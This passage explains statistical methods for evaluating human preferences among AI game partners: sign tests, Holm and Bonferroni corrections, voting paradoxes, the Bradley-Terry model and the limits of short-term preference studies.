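The sign test shows how easily such a split could occur by chance. It treats each player as a coin toss, as if every player were equally likely to prefer either partner. A split of at least 45 to 15 in either direction has a probability of about 0.0001. For 9 to 3, the calculation is short enough to do by hand. Twelve players can answer in 2¹² = 4,096 ways, and in 220 + 66 + 12 + 1 = 299 of them at least nine prefer partner A. Doubling this to include the cases where at least nine prefer partner B gives

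p = 2 × 299 / 4,096 ≈ 0.15

The same margin is stronger evidence with 60 people than with 12. To reach p < 0.05, a group of 12 has to split at least 10 to 2, a margin of 0.67, while a group of 60 has to split at least 39 to 21, a margin of 0.30.

One of the odder results in the Hierarchical Language Agent study may be due to chance. When judging whether messages were correct, the volunteers preferred the partner with the weaker language model by about 0.20. If all 60 answered without ties, 36 chose that partner and 24 chose the other. A split at least that uneven would occur about 15% of the time if people had no preference. The explanations based on the other partner's slowness may still be right.

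A small p value makes chance an unlikely explanation for a result, but it doesn't rule out other explanations. Fukushima and colleagues used a sign test on recorded Hanabi games to compare Full, which predicts how people will read its hints, with Outer, which doesn't. For 57 of the 69 people who had played with both, Full's hints gave more help beyond their literal content than Outer's did (p < 0.001). But Fukushima and colleagues warn that practice, order or differences between decks could have contributed, because people chose how long to keep playing.

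Tests also become less trustworthy when researchers run many of them. Four partners form six pairs. If people had no preferences at all and the six tests were independent, the chance of at least one p value below 0.05 would be

1 − 0.95⁶ ≈ 0.26

The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each p value must be below 0.05 / 6, or about 0.0083. Holm's version is less strict but gives the same protection against false positives. It compares the smallest p value with 0.05 / 6, the next with 0.05 / 5, and so on, and stops at the first one that fails. Suppose the six p values are 0.001, 0.006, 0.012, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.30. Five are below 0.05, but only three pass Holm's test and two pass Bonferroni's.

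In the paper that introduced GAMMA, 13 of 16 score comparisons remained significant after correction with Holm's method. However, one corrected p value is about 10⁻¹¹³, far smaller than 80 independent players could produce with a difference of that size. The calculation must have treated many more than 80 observations as independent, and correcting for the number of tests can't fix that error.

### The same ballots, different winners

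Even with a complete set of rankings, researchers have to choose how to summarise them. Suppose ten players rank three partners like this:

| Players | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 3 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | B | A |

Of the ten players, four chose partner A first, three chose B and three chose C. But the six who didn't choose A all prefer both B and C to it. Partner B also beats C by seven to three, so B wins both of its comparisons and A loses both. If a study reported only first choices, A would appear to be the favourite even though most players ranked it last. The counts of first choices in the PIP and CooT studies have the same weakness, although PIP's lead was far too large for it to matter.

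Zhang and colleagues summarised their rankings with points instead. If a first place earns three points, a second place two and a third place one, B has 23 points, C has 19 and A has 18. Here the points agree with the comparisons between pairs, but the two methods can disagree. Suppose six players rank the partners A, B, C and four rank them B, C, A. Six of the ten prefer A to B, but B has 24 points and A has 22.

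Partner C causes this reversal, although nobody ranks it first. The four players who prefer B also place C above A, so A gets only third-place points from them. With C removed, and two points for first place and one for second, A leads by 16 to 14. Researchers who add a weak partner to a study can therefore change which strong partner comes first on points, even if no player changes their mind about the strong ones.

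Sometimes there is no overall winner. Three players are enough:

| Player | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | A | B | C |
| Ben | B | C | A |
| Cleo | C | A | B |

Ana ranks the AI partners A, B, C, Ben ranks them B, C, A, and Cleo ranks them C, A, B. By two to one, the players prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. These majority preferences form a cycle even though each player's ranking is consistent. The three partners also tie on first choices and on points.

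A researcher who compared only A with B and B with C would probably conclude that A was the best, without noticing that most players prefer C to A. Researchers can avoid this mistake by publishing how many players gave each complete ranking, which takes six rows for three partners. Four partners have 24 possible rankings, so a table of all the pairwise results is more practical.

### One strength for each partner

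Researchers can also combine pairwise choices with the Bradley-Terry model, named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. The model gives each partner a strength, s, and assumes that

probability of preferring A to B = s_A / (s_A + s_B)

If A, B and C have strengths of 4, 2 and 1, the model predicts that people will prefer A to B two times in three, B to C two times in three, and A to C four times in five. Fitting the model means finding the strengths that make the observed choices most likely. Only the ratios between strengths matter, so doubling every strength leaves the predictions the same.

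The model is useful when each player meets only some of the partners. For example, in the study by Li and colleagues, the average preference for COLE was 0.85 over FCP and 0.70 over population-based training. If these were the shares of students who preferred COLE, the odds in its favour would be 5.7 to 1 and 2.3 to 1. Dividing the first by the second would give population-based training odds of 2.4 to 1 over FCP, or a 71% chance that a player would prefer it.

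No student compared those two partners, so the 71% depends entirely on the model. The model assumes that a partner's strength is the same whichever other partner it is compared with, which may not be true right after a round with COLE. The model also can't represent a cycle of preferences. For Ana, Ben and Cleo, it gives all three partners equal strength and predicts an even split for every pair, although every pair split two to one.

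Researchers can check the fit by comparing predicted and observed preferences. For the ten players who split four, three and three, the model puts the partners in the order B, C, A:

| Comparison | Observed | Predicted |
|---|---|---|
| B over A | 60% | 67% |
| B over C | 70% | 63% |
| C over A | 60% | 53% |

Gaps of seven percentage points mean little with ten players, but with a thousand they would be a sign that a single strength rating for each partner isn't enough.

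The basic model also ignores order, but researchers can add a term for it:

log-odds of preferring A to B = log s_A − log s_B + advantage of coming second

The last term is positive if A came second and negative if B did. If players met the partners in both orders, the data can show how large the advantage of coming second is.

The rating model also assumes that everyone has the same tastes apart from random variation, and this is harder to fix. In *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (2026), people chose between pairs of screen designs, and any two people agreed on the better design only 62% of the time, compared with about 50% by chance. Tastes in AI partners may be more alike than tastes in screen designs, but Siu and colleagues found in 2021 that experienced Hanabi players and novices judged Other-Play differently. If experts prefer one partner and an equal number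 of beginners prefer the other just as strongly, the model gives both partners the same strength, as it would if nobody had a preference. Estimating strengths separately for the two groups would reveal the disagreement, if each group is large enough.

### What players can't tell after a few rounds

A careful study of preferences can show which partner people like after playing with it, usually for less than an hour. Attig and colleagues point out that none of their three studies examined a long-term partnership. In Hanabi, people rated each partner after two games. They might get bored with a predictable partner after 50 games, or learn to value a difficult one. To find out, researchers would have to invite the same people back over several weeks, ask them again and record who keeps playing.

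Preferences are also poor evidence of safety, because serious failures can be rare. Suppose a partner does something dangerous in one round out of every hundred, and 60 people each play one round with it. The chance that none of them sees a failure is 0.99⁶⁰, or about 55%. If one person sees it and ranks the partner last, the overall ranking hardly changes. To find such failures, researchers need to run many more rounds, including some with deliberately awkward situations, and check the behaviour logs.

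Players also can't reliably judge how much a partner helped them improve. They may enjoy playing with one that does most of the work but learn little from it. Asking players about their own contribution may not help, since those in Attig and colleagues' study rated it about the same with a good partner as with a bad one.

A better test of how much a partner teaches people is to have them play alone before and after their time with it, while another group spends the same time practising alone. If the first group's solo score rises from 60 to 100 and the other group's rises from 60 to 110, people would have learned more without the partner, however much they liked it.
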